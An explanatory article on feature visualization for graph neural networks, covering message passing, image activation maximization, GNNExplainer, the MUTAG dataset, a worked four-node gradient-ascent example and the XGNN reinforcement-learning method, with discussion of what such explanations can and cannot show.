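# Feature visualization on graph neural networks: optimizing a random graph to show what a network has learned about a class

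## Graph neural networks and feature visualization

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and so can a road map or a social network. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. One common use is classification. For example, laboratory tests of a compound are slow and expensive, but a GNN trained on compounds with known results can predict the outcome for new ones. The trained network consists of large tables of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whether a prediction depends on a particular group of atoms or on some accident of the training data.

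Feature visualization is one way to look for that rule. Researchers start from an arbitrary input, change it in small steps until the network assigns it strongly to one class, and then examine the result. The technique comes from image recognition, where it produces pictures, but when applied to a GNN it produces an explanation graph. It is hard to tell whether such a graph shows what the network learned, and part of this difficulty also arises with images.

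### How a graph neural network classifies a molecule

Hydrogen cyanide, HCN, has three atoms in a row. Its adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per atom, with a 1 wherever a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere:

| | H | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **N** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric because a bond has no direction. It records only whether two atoms are bonded, so the triple bond between carbon and nitrogen gets the same 1 as the single bond between hydrogen and carbon. The node features identify each atom's element, usually with a list that has a 1 in that element's position and 0s elsewhere. Here the lists are (1,0,0) for hydrogen, (0,1,0) for carbon and (0,0,1) for nitrogen.

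Most GNNs process this input through a stack of message-passing layers. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) divides a layer into three computations. Here, h_i denotes node i's vector at the start of the layer.

1. For each pair of neighbors, compute a message from their two vectors and the relation r_ij between them: m_ij = MSG(h_i, h_j, r_ij).
2. For each node, combine the messages from all its neighbors into one: M_i = AGG({m_ij}).
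3. Compute the node's new vector from the combined message and the old vector: h_i′ = UPDATE(M_i, h_i).

The combining step is usually a sum, an average or a maximum. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the result not depend on the order of the messages, since the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary.

Take a stripped-down layer in which each message is simply the neighbor's vector, AGG is a sum, and UPDATE adds the node's own vector. After one layer hydrogen holds (1,1,0), carbon (1,1,1) and nitrogen (0,1,1). Hydrogen's vector now reflects the carbon next to it but not the nitrogen beyond. After a second layer it is (2,2,1), and the last entry carries information from two bonds away. In general K layers bring in information from up to K steps away. A real layer also multiplies the vectors by trained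 weights and applies a nonlinear function. In the popular graph convolutional network, as Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, write it, the whole layer is

X′ = f(D^(−1/2) Â D^(−1/2) X W),

where X holds the node vectors, Â is the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal so that each node also receives its own vector, D rescales for the number of neighbors, W contains the trained weights and f is the nonlinear function. The adjacency matrix enters this formula as an ordinary table of numbers. The arithmetic would go through just as well if one of its entries were 0.4, which matters later.

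To classify the whole molecule, the network has to get from one vector per atom to one vector for the graph. This step, pooling, can again be a sum. After two of the simplified layers it gives (5,7,5) for hydrogen cyanide. That vector is the graph's embedding. A last set of trained weights turns the embedding into one number per class, the class score s_c, and the softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities that add up to 1:

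p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the second score falls to −3, the probability of the first class rises to 0.99, although its own score has not changed. A method that maximizes the probability can therefore succeed without finding a graph more typical of the class.

### Feature visualization on images

Training a network means adjusting its weights to fit given inputs. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input. If f(x) is the output of interest for an image x, the gradient ∇f(x) lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the output would rise if that pixel got brighter. The procedure takes a small step in that direction, many times over:

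x ← x + η∇f(x),

with η the size of the step.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and called it activation maximization. They applied it to single units in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Each run began with random pixel values between 0 and 1. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training images, so that the activation could not grow merely because the pixel values did. They tried nine random starts per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a function this complicated could easily have had many separate peaks.

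Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved from inner units to whole classes. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and for each category c they looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. They began with an all-zero image. They chose the class score over the class probability for the reason given above, that the probability also rises when the other scores fall, and when they tried the probability anyway the pictures were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, likewise got better pictures from scores. They were less sure why, and suggested that optimizing through the softmax function may simply be harder.

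Without constraints, the procedure produces poor images, filled with fine, meaningless texture to which the network responds strongly. Olah and colleagues do not claim to understand this fully, but they trace part of it to the operations that shrink an image network's input from layer to layer. Backpropagating through those operations creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and repeated steps add that pattern to the image. They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. Training constrains the network's output only on natural photographs, but gradient ascent can produce images unlike any photograph.

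The remedy is regularization, which pushes the optimization toward natural-looking inputs. One method penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image at each step, though this also suppresses real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third trains a second model on real images and searches only among the images it generates. The third method gives the most realistic pictures, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model, a trade-off that also arises with graphs.

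Even a clean picture may show less about a network than it seems to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to a standard image classifier that let them choose what its last-layer visualizations showed, while the share of photographs it classified correctly fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They then tested the unaltered classifier. If a visualization of the class "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues allow for some mismatch in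 the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch in the middle layers is harder to excuse because those are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The test covers one visualization method and one network, and passing it would not prove a method sound.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose the optimization works perfectly and reveals the inputs where f is highest and lowest, along with both values. Guessing the midpoint for every other input then gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. They prove that for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a smaller error, because for every function there is another with the same highest and lowest points on which the prediction is off by at least that much. There is also no guaranteed way to tell whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.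 Guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, for instance that f is a straight-line function of a single variable.

The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular picture may still be informative about a particular network, but the picture alone cannot establish that it is. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Their argument does not depend on the inputs being pixels. The theorem does not consider that a GNN's output is the same however the nodes are numbered, but it is hard to see how that extra structure alone would let the highest point of a function determine the rest.

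### What changes with graphs

Yuan, Tang and colleagues list three obstacles to carrying the method over to graphs.

Gradient ascent works by small changes, but an edge is either present or absent. One can compute a gradient for an entry of the adjacency matrix, since the formula for a layer accepts any number there, but a step along it might produce a bond of strength 0.03, which has no chemical meaning. Trying every possibility is also impractical, because ten nodes have 45 pairs and so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to place the edges, even before choosing the atoms. Later methods avoid the problem either by relaxation, as in *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which lets edges take values between 0 and 1 during the search, or by reinforcement learning, as in XGNN, which adds one edge at a time and needs no gradient with respect to the edges.

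Many graphs are also invalid. Adding a 1 between hydrogen and nitrogen in the table for hydrogen cyanide closes the chain into a triangle in which hydrogen has two bonds, though it can form only one. The GNN will still compute a class score for the triangle, and the score may be high. Images have no comparable rule, since any array of pixel values is a picture. Whether a molecule obeys chemical valence, the number of bonds each atom can form, is a yes-or-no condition, so it cannot simply go into the objective as a term with a gradient.

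Graphs are also harder for people to interpret than images. Anyone can see that a picture of a dog with five eyes is wrong and still recognize the dog. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that people have no such intuitive understanding of graphs, and that in chemistry and biology even specialists may not know which structures matter. This makes the noise problem worse, because people can recognize nonsense in an optimized image, but a meaningless graph of twelve nodes may look no stranger to most of them than a real molecule.

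### Explaining a class and explaining one prediction

Feature visualization gives a model-level explanation, which covers a class as a whole and doesn't start from a particular input. Most work on explaining GNNs has had a narrower aim, to identify which parts of a single graph led to a particular prediction. GNNExplainer is the standard example.

It takes a trained network and a graph that the network has classified, and attaches an adjustable number to every edge. A sigmoid function squeezes these numbers, collected in a mask M, into the range from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the adjacency matrix by them entry by entry, so that each edge passes on more or less of its message. It then adjusts M by gradient descent to minimize

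−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X),

where y is the predicted class, X the node features, σ the sigmoid and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. Further penalties favor small masks with values close to 0 or 1. At the end the program drops the edges with low values and keeps the rest as the explanation. A second mask does the same for the node features. Ying and colleagues derive the objective from information theory: the part of the graph worth keeping is the part that leaves the least uncertainty about the network's output.

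Tests of GNNExplainer used artificial data with known answers. One dataset was a random network of 300 nodes with 80 small house-shaped motifs attached, where a node's class depended on its position in a house. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer identified the correct edges 17.1 percent more accurately on average than the alternatives, which used raw gradients or attention weights. On molecules, it identified carbon rings and the groups NO₂ and NH₂.

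The mask can only weaken edges that already exist, so the explanation is always a piece of a real graph, and valence and recognizability are not much of a problem. Fractional edges are still a problem during the search. Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that any value strictly between 0 and 1 may introduce new meaning or noise into the input, and the same applies to relaxed edges in feature visualization. The larger limitation is that each explanation covers a single molecule. To learn how the network treats mutagens in general, an expert would have to compare a great many explanations and work out what they have in common. Ying and colleagues propose aligning several explanations and merging them into a prototype, but describe the alignment as difficult in practice. A model-level method is meant to find the general pattern directly, but it is less precise, and the pattern may not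 exist in any real graph.

### The MUTAG dataset

Many experiments on GNN explanations use MUTAG, a small dataset of 188 molecules. It goes back to a 1991 paper by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues, *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, which gathered published results of the Ames test, a test of whether a substance causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, 125 of the molecules have high mutagenic activity and 63 have little or none, and the average molecule has 26 atoms. The node features distinguish seven kinds of atom, according to *RelEx* (2020).

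GNNInterpreter produced an explanation graph for the mutagenic class that contains nitro groups (NO₂, one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens), the expected sign of a mutagen. But all 188 molecules, including the 63 inactive ones, are nitro compounds, as the title of the 1991 paper indicates, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate the classes. The number of nitro groups or their surroundings might separate them. Debnath and colleagues found that activity depended mainly on how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water and on the energy of one of its molecular orbitals. They also found that molecules with three or more fused rings were much more potent than those with one or two. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) likewise treats nitro groups as direct warning signs and the ring systems as a separate influence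 on mutagenicity.

The name MUTAG also causes some confusion. A later and larger collection, properly called Mutagenicity, has 4,337 molecules and comes from a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on a "MUTAG" that also has 4,337 molecules, although they cite the 1991 paper for it. For the larger set, too, papers disagree about the correct explanation. *NICE* (2026) counts both NO₂ and NH₂. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) accepts only a nitro group attached to a benzene ring, on the ground that enzymes must activate NH₂ before it becomes fully mutagenic and the data exclude tests with such activation.

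A network could classify the 188 molecules well by counting nitro groups, responding to fused rings, or both. A chemist would expect nitro groups to matter, but that does not show which of these the network does.

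## A worked example: gradient ascent on a four-node graph

Gradient ascent is easier to follow when the network's rule is known and fits on one line. The following example is invented for illustration.

The network takes a graph with four nodes. Each node i carries a single number x_i as its feature, and one round of message passing adds up the features of its neighbors:

m_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j.

The score of the graph is the sum of the squares of these messages:

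S = Σ_i m_i².

Suppose for now that every feature is 1. Then m_i is simply the number of neighbors of node i, called its degree d_i, and S is the sum of the squared degrees. Four nodes have six possible edges. Relaxation gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and d_i becomes the total weight of the edges at node i. A budget holds the sum of all six weights at 3, which is enough for three whole edges. Raising the weight of the edge between i and j raises d_i and d_j equally, so the gradient is

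∂S/∂a_ij = 2(d_i + d_j).

Edges between well-connected nodes therefore have the largest gradients, and they grow while the others shrink. This is appropriate here because the network measures only degree. In *Network Design through Graph Neural Networks*, Loveland and Caceres (2023) analyzed a simplified two-layer GNN that classifies single nodes and found a similar but inappropriate bias. Edges at high-degree nodes, and edges close to the node being classified, tend to get larger gradients whether or not they matter to the task.

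### Why the starting graph is random

A neutral start gives all six edges a weight of 0.5. Each node then has degree 1.5, the score is 4 × 1.5² = 9, and every edge has the same gradient, 2(1.5 + 1.5) = 6.

A step along this gradient would raise all the weights and exceed the budget, so a correction has to follow. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) worked out the correction for a related problem, finding a few edge changes that mislead a GNN. It subtracts one constant from every weight and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with the constant chosen so that the total meets the budget. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises from 0.5 to 1.1, the constant is 0.6, and each weight returns to 0.5, so the search never moves. Its starting point is also the worst possible one, because the degrees always add up to 6 and the sum of their squares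 is lowest when they are equal.

The same thing happens with any GNN. Because the numbering of the nodes does not affect its output, renumbering them and then taking a gradient step gives the same result as taking the step and then renumbering. Functions with this property are called equivariant. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) proves that an equivariant function's output has at least as much symmetry as its input, so if all nodes and all edges start out alike, they stay alike at every later step. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (Hendriks, Rokoš and colleagues, 2025) shows the same obstacle in prediction, using a square of four nodes with identical values. The correct output raises one pair of opposite corners by 5 and lowers the other pair, with either pair equally likely to rise. An ordinary GNN cannot favor one pair over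 the other.

The tie breaks only if the starting weights are unequal. If edge 1–2 starts at 0.6, edge 3–4 at 0.4, and the rest at 0.5, the gradients are 6.4, 5.6 and 6, respectively. After one step of size 0.1 and the correction, the weights are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.5, so the difference between edges 1–2 and 3–4 has grown by 40 percent. It keeps growing until edge 1–2 reaches 1 and edge 3–4 reaches 0.

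The search stops again there, with a score of 10 and four edges still at 0.5. In the uneven starting graph, nodes 1 and 2 were interchangeable, and so were nodes 3 and 4. By Xie and Smidt's result, every later graph keeps this symmetry, so the four remaining edges have equal gradients. A carefully chosen nudge can therefore still leave some edges tied. Independent random noise on every edge almost never does, which is the main reason for starting from a random graph.

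### Two pictures of one rule

With noise on every edge, the search ends at a graph with three whole edges. There are 20 ways to place three edges on four numbered nodes, but they form only three shapes if the numbering is ignored: a star, in which one node is joined to the other three; a triangle, with the fourth node isolated; and a path through all four nodes.

| Shape | Degrees | Score | Gradients of its edges | Gradients of absent edges |
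|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Triangle and isolated node | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 12 | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Path | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 10 | 6, 8, 6 | 6, 6, 4 |

The star and the triangle are both local maxima. Moving a small weight t from a present edge to an absent one gains 4t and loses 8t, apart from terms in t² that are negligible when t is small. The path is different, because its end edges and two of the absent edges have the same gradient. Take the path 3–1–2–4 and move weight t from its end edge 2–4 to the absent edge 1–4. The degrees of nodes 1 and 2 become 2 + t and 2 − t, and the score becomes

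(2 + t)² + (2 − t)² + 1 + 1 = 10 + 2t².

The score rises all the way to the star at t = 1. Moving the weight to edge 2–3 instead gives the same formula and ends at a triangle. A search that starts exactly at the path graph would stay there because the gradient shows no gain, but almost any disturbance sends it to one of the two maxima.

Whether the search produces a star or a triangle depends on the starting graph. Replacing every weight a with 1 − a keeps the total at 3 and changes each degree d to 3 − d. The score stays the same, because Σ(3 − d_i)² = 36 − 6 × 6 + Σd_i², but every star becomes a triangle and vice versa. The two shapes are therefore equally likely if the starting noise is as likely to push a weight up as down. A researcher who runs the search once sees only one of them, and even five runs with fresh noise have a 6 percent chance of all producing the same shape.

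For a fixed number of edges, the rule is to maximize the number of pairs of edges that share a node. *Sum of squares of degrees in a graph* (Ábrego, Fernández-Merchant and colleagues, 2008) points out that this is the same as maximizing the sum of squared degrees. In the star, all three pairs of edges meet at the hub. In the triangle, each pair meets at a different corner, and in the path, the two end edges do not meet. Someone who saw only the star would probably conclude that the network detects hubs, and someone who saw only the triangle would conclude that it detects rings. Both would be wrong, although the optimization worked perfectly each time. A careful reader who saw both pictures might arrive at the rule, but only by guessing.

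Exact ties like this one are not typical. According to Ábrego and colleagues, no combination of node and edge counts has more than six different best graphs, and only nine nodes with eighteen edges has six. But the search can also stop at a graph that scores below the best. With six edges on seven nodes, a star scores 42, while four fully connected nodes with three isolated ones score only 36. Both are local maxima, so the search ends at the lower-scoring graph from some starting points.

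Running the search many times and keeping the highest-scoring graph would remove the lower-scoring one, but the highest score does not always give the most informative picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example with images, using a model that predicts brain responses. Among several restarts targeting a brain region that responds to faces, the one with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face. The paper recommends looking through a set of restarts instead of picking the top scorer. It also reports that runs with the same seed drifted apart because of small differences in the computer's arithmetic, although the results remained face-like. In the four-node example, such a difference could decide between a star and a triangle if the start were close enough to a tie.

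### Letting the node features vary

So far only the edges have changed. If the features vary too, x_k enters the message of every neighbor i of node k, with coefficient a_ik, so

∂S/∂x_k = 2 Σ_i a_ik m_i.

The edge gradient in its general form is

∂S/∂a_ij = 2(m_i x_j + m_j x_i),

which reduces to the earlier formula when all features are 1. If all features start at 0, every message is 0 and both gradients vanish, whatever the edges are. The score is 0, the lowest it can be, and gradient ascent cannot leave it.

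Reversing the sign of every feature leaves the score unchanged, so there is a tie here as well. Xie and Smidt illustrate this with the curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which has equally low points at 1 and −1 and zero slope midway between them. Starting close to zero is also a problem. With all features at 0.01 instead of 1, the feature gradients are 100 times smaller and the edge gradients 10,000 times smaller, so the edges hardly move until the features have grown. Layers in real networks usually add constants, which can keep the gradient from vanishing completely, but many also contain units that output 0 and have zero slope over half their input range.

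A vanishing gradient can also leave meaningless details in the finished visualization. The node outside the triangle has no neighbors, so the gradient of its feature is 0 and the feature keeps the value it had when the node lost its last edge. In a molecule, this would appear as a disconnected atom whose element depended partly on the random starting graph.

The features need a limit of their own, since doubling them all quadruples the score. The choice of limit affects the answer, even though the network stays the same. If each feature must lie between 0 and 1, every feature that affects the score rises to 1, and the star and the triangle still tie at 12. If the sum of the squared features is held at 4, similar to the rescaling that Erhan and colleagues applied to images, the best star still scores 12 but the triangle reaches 16, because the isolated node's feature falls to 0 and each corner's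 rises to about 1.15.

### What happens without a budget

With all features at 1, the gradient 2(d_i + d_j) is never negative. Without a budget, every weight therefore rises to 1, and the search ends at the complete graph, in which every node has three neighbors and the score is 36. The uniform start works well, as does any other start except the empty graph, where all degrees and gradients are 0. But the complete graph reveals very little, since it would also score highest if the network merely counted edges.

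*GNNInterpreter* includes a budget penalty to keep explanation graphs from growing without limit by repeating the same pattern. The choice of budget also affects the resulting graph. With a total weight of 4 instead of 3, the four-node example has a single local maximum, a triangle with the fourth node attached to one corner, which scores 18.

### Rounding the weights

Each edge in an explanation graph is either present or absent, so any fractional weights from a relaxed search must be rounded. In the four-node example, a search that runs to the end needs no rounding because the score has local maxima only where all weights are 0 or 1. With a real GNN, the highest score may be at a weight of 0.4. A search may also stop early, and the resulting graph then depends heavily on how the weights are rounded.

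The uniform start, with six weights of 0.5 and a score of 9, is an extreme case. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) looks for small changes to a graph that flip a GNN's prediction, and its method keeps an edge if its value after a sigmoid is at least 0.5. That cutoff would turn the uniform weights into the complete graph, with a score of 36 and twice the permitted edges. If the weights had to exceed 0.5, no edges would remain and the score would be 0. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, which stays within the budget, but here all six weights are tied.

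Xu and colleagues instead treat the weights as probabilities, draw several random graphs and keep the best one that fits the budget. GNNInterpreter also draws its final graph from its learned edge probabilities. With uniform weights, all 64 possible graphs are equally likely, and 8 of them are stars or triangles. Twenty draws would therefore have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of these answers without gradient ascent. The relaxed graph with uniform weights scores 9, but the 64 graphs score 12 on average, because random variation in the degrees adds to the sum of squares. So a relaxed graph's score can differ even from the average score of the graphs it represents.

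One could round at every step, so that the network only ever receives whole edges, but ordinary rounding is flat almost everywhere and passes back no gradient. Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024), in *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, use a slightly sloped version,

[x]_sloped = [x] + a(x − [x]),

where [x] is x rounded to the nearest whole number and a sets the slope. With a = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.98. That is close to a whole edge, but Therrien and colleagues found that such small remainders can noticeably change a GNN's prediction. They therefore added noise around the whole numbers while training their networks, to make them less sensitive. This remedy is of little use to someone who has to explain a network that is already trained.

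### Choosing a starting graph

A uniform start fails under a budget because it favors no edge over another. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image without this problem, probably because their image network has separate weights for different positions and so does not process all pixels the same way. A GNN processes all nodes the same way unless their features or connections differ.

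Random starting weights break the tie, and over many runs the search most often ends at the maxima it can reach from the largest share of starts, which may not be the ones that best express the rule. In many GNN methods, weights that start close to 0 or 1 also barely respond to the gradient, because each edge weight is stored as the sigmoid of an unbounded number. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. GNNInterpreter reduces this effect by penalizing large values of the underlying numbers.

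On larger graphs, weights around 0.5 are far from anything the network saw in training. A molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds uses 13 percent of its 153 possible edges, whereas a weight of 0.5 on every edge would give each atom the equivalent of 8.5 bonds. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting with the same fraction of edges as a reference graph, placed at random. It draws the starting features from a distribution with the mean and spread of the reference graph's features. This favors graphs about as sparse as the data but does nothing to make them chemically valid.

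The remaining option is to start from a real graph. Therrien and colleagues used random graphs for their general method but existing molecules for one task, because their network predicted the relevant property much better on such molecules. The result then tends to stay close to the start. In the four-node example, a search that starts at a star remains at that star. De Sanctis and colleagues want the result to stay close, since they are looking for the smallest change that flips a prediction, but this is a drawback when the aim is to describe a whole class. They also want to add edges, which a mask like GNNExplainer's cannot do because its gradient is 0 wherever an edge is absent. They therefore optimize the matrix entries directly and add a little random noise to the real graph to break ties.

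An optimization that starts from a blend of two real examples can end at one of them instead of a compromise. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) started image optimizations from blends of two pictures, and the result became one or the other instead of merging them. The same happens here when the search starts halfway between a star and a triangle that share two edges. At that point the score is 11, and the two unshared edges each have a weight of 0.5 and equal gradients, so any noise that favors one edge sends the search to the shape that contains it.

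## XGNN: building the graph edge by edge with reinforcement learning

XGNN never uses a fractional edge, so it has nothing to round. It starts from a single node and adds whole edges one at a time, and a second neural network, the generator, chooses each edge. Yuan and colleagues train the generator by reinforcement learning: a program tries out actions, receives a number that rates each one, and gradually makes the highly rated actions more likely. The goal is the graph to which the trained classifier f assigns the highest probability of a chosen class c:

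G* = argmax_G P(f(G) = c).

The idea of growing a graph this way came from programs that design new molecules. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) describes one that adds pieces and bonds step by step, checking valence after each addition. XGNN works similarly but rates the growing graph by the output of the classifier under study.

### One step of the generator

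Suppose the graph so far is a carbon atom joined to a nitrogen atom, and the data contain seven kinds of atom. The generator receives these two nodes and seven unconnected candidates, one of each kind, and chooses the two ends of a new edge.

1. For the starting node, graph convolutional layers compute a vector for each of the nine nodes, and a small network turns the vectors into probabilities. A mask rules out the candidates, because the edge has to begin in the existing graph. The program then draws carbon or nitrogen at random according to the probabilities.
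2. For the ending node, another small network receives the nine vectors along with that of the starting node and produces new probabilities. This time the mask rules out only the starting node.

If the program draws nitrogen and then the oxygen candidate, the graph becomes a chain of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. All seven kinds of atom remain available, so the next step can attach another oxygen to the nitrogen and complete a nitro group. An edge between two atoms already in the graph closes a ring instead of adding an atom. The program has 2 × 8 = 16 choices in this example and 72 once the graph has six atoms, far fewer than the number of whole graphs.

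An edge is all or nothing, but the probability of choosing it varies smoothly with the generator's weights. Training can therefore use a gradient with respect to those weights and needs none with respect to the edges. If p_start and p_end are the probabilities of the two choices made at step t, and R_t is the reward, the generator's weights follow the gradient that lowers

−R_t (log p_start + log p_end).

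This makes the two choices more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would discourage rewarded choices and is presumably a slip.) The classifier affects the update only through the number R_t. As Yuan and colleagues point out in their survey, XGNN therefore needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it can explain a network whose weights are inaccessible.

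### The reward and the rollouts

Let p(G) be the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class for a graph G, and ℓ the number of classes. The reward for reaching the graph G_{t+1} is

R_t = [p(G_{t+1}) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ × (average of p − 1/ℓ over m rollouts) + λ₂R_rule.

Subtracting 1/ℓ makes the first term positive only if the probability is better than an even split among the classes.

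The second term is there because the classifier's output for an unfinished graph can be a poor predictor of its output for the finished one. In a rollout, the generator continues from G_{t+1} until it reaches the limit on steps or nodes, and the classifier then evaluates the finished graph. Yuan and colleagues average ten rollouts at each step. Suppose the classifier gives the carbon–nitrogen pair only a 40 percent probability of being mutagenic, but the ten finished graphs average 80 percent because many contain a nitro group. With two classes and λ₁ = 1, the first two terms add up to −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the program keeps the nitrogen. Without rollouts, it would have removed the nitrogen, because XGNN undoes any step with a negative reward. *Implementing XGNN* (SimonBele, 2023) describes a later version for the PyTorch Geometric library whose rollouts look only one step ahead, which would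 help less in a case like this.

The last term penalizes graphs that break hand-written rules. For all data, no more than one edge may join any pair of nodes, and the graph may not exceed a fixed number of nodes. For molecules, Yuan and colleagues add that no atom may have more neighbors than its valence allows. The reward can include yes-or-no rules like these because it doesn't have to be differentiable.

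In the experiments, the program undoes any step that breaks a rule, because the reward for that step is always negative. On molecules, a violation sets the whole reward to −1. On the artificial graphs, it subtracts 1, and the other two terms always add up to less than 1.

### Cyclic and acyclic graphs

To test XGNN on a known rule, Yuan and colleagues built a dataset called Is_Acyclic, in which a graph's class depends on whether it contains a cycle. The cyclic graphs are grids, simple rings, wheels and circular ladders, and the acyclic ones are stars, paths and two kinds of tree. The average graph has 28 nodes and 30 edges. The classifier takes each node's degree as its only feature, applies two graph convolutional layers, averages the node vectors and ends in one fully connected layer. It classified 97.8 percent of its training graphs correctly.

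The second test used a classifier trained on MUTAG, with three graph convolutional layers, the same averaging and two fully connected layers. It reached 96.3 percent accuracy on its training data. For both datasets, Yuan and colleagues generated graphs with the maximum number of nodes set to each value from three to seven.

| Target class | Node limit | Class probability | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
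| Cyclic | 3 | 0.754 | A triangle |
| Cyclic | 4 to 7 | Above 0.999 | All contain cycles |
| Acyclic | 3 to 7 | 0.963 to 0.9999 | None contain cycles |
| Mutagenic | 3 to 7 | At least 0.9999 | Carbon rings and nitro groups are common |
| Non-mutagenic | 3 to 7 | At least 0.9999 | Chlorine is common, sometimes with bromine and fluorine |

On Is_Acyclic, the graphs look exactly right, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the classifier very likely detects cycles. But it gives the triangle a probability of only 0.754, so it cannot be detecting them reliably.

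Every node in a ring of any size, including a triangle, has degree 2, so message passing gives all of them the same vector. The graph embedding is the average of these vectors, so a ring of 600 nodes has the same embedding as a triangle, and the classifier gives both the same probability of being cyclic, 0.754. Cutting one edge of the large ring leaves a path, which has no cycle. After two layers, only the three nodes nearest each end of the path can have different vectors from before. The other 594 are unchanged, so the average hardly changes. As a path gets longer, its predicted probability of being cyclic approaches 0.754, so beyond some length the classifier must label it cyclic.

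The calculation also shows that the graphs with four to seven nodes cannot be plain rings, since they all scored above 0.999. Some of their nodes must have a degree other than 2, so the classifier responds to something besides the ring.

The classifier may have relied on the share of nodes with only one neighbor, rather than on whether the graph contains a cycle. Every tree has such end nodes, while grids, rings, wheels and ladders normally have none. A classifier that measured this share could separate most of the training graphs, and XGNN could produce equally convincing pictures from it. A ring with one extra node attached to each of its nodes would help to tell the two rules apart, because it has a cycle but half its nodes are end nodes. Yuan and colleagues did not test graphs of this kind.

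### Molecules

The graphs XGNN generated for MUTAG are too small to show much about whether the classifier has captured the chemistry of mutagens, though Yuan and colleagues take their carbon rings and nitro groups as a sign that it may have. The classifier's data omit hydrogen, and the generated graphs are limited to seven atoms. A benzene ring with a nitro group has nine non-hydrogen atoms, so none of the graphs can contain one. Three fused six-membered rings, which Debnath and colleagues linked to much higher potency, need at least 13, so XGNN could not have shown whether the classifier relies on fused rings.

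The probabilities also differ little between the graphs. Graphs of three atoms already reach 0.9999, so a better graph could raise the probability by at most 0.0001. Many different graphs probably get about the same probability, and chance may determine which one the generator finds. The class score could still distinguish them, but XGNN's reward uses the probability.

Averaging the node vectors also makes small graphs look extreme. The classifier responds to the share of a molecule's atoms that belong to nitro groups, not directly to the number of groups. One nitro group makes up 60 percent of a five-atom graph but only 17 percent of an average MUTAG molecule, which has 18 atoms. The near-certain predictions for the generated graphs therefore may not hold for real molecules with the same group.

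A graph generated for the non-mutagenic class is also hard to interpret if it contains only carbon and halogens such as chlorine. Such a graph resembles neither class, since even the inactive molecules in MUTAG are nitro compounds. It may show how the classifier treats unfamiliar inputs, but perhaps little about how it recognizes inactive nitro compounds.

### A starting node instead of a random graph

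XGNN draws each edge at random, so it can start from a single node without the noise that relaxed searches need to break ties. The outcome still depends on chance, through these draws and the generator's initial weights. Training makes the choices that led to a high-reward graph more likely, and the reward has no term for variety. In the four-node example, a generator that happened to build stars early in training could keep building them and never show the triangle.

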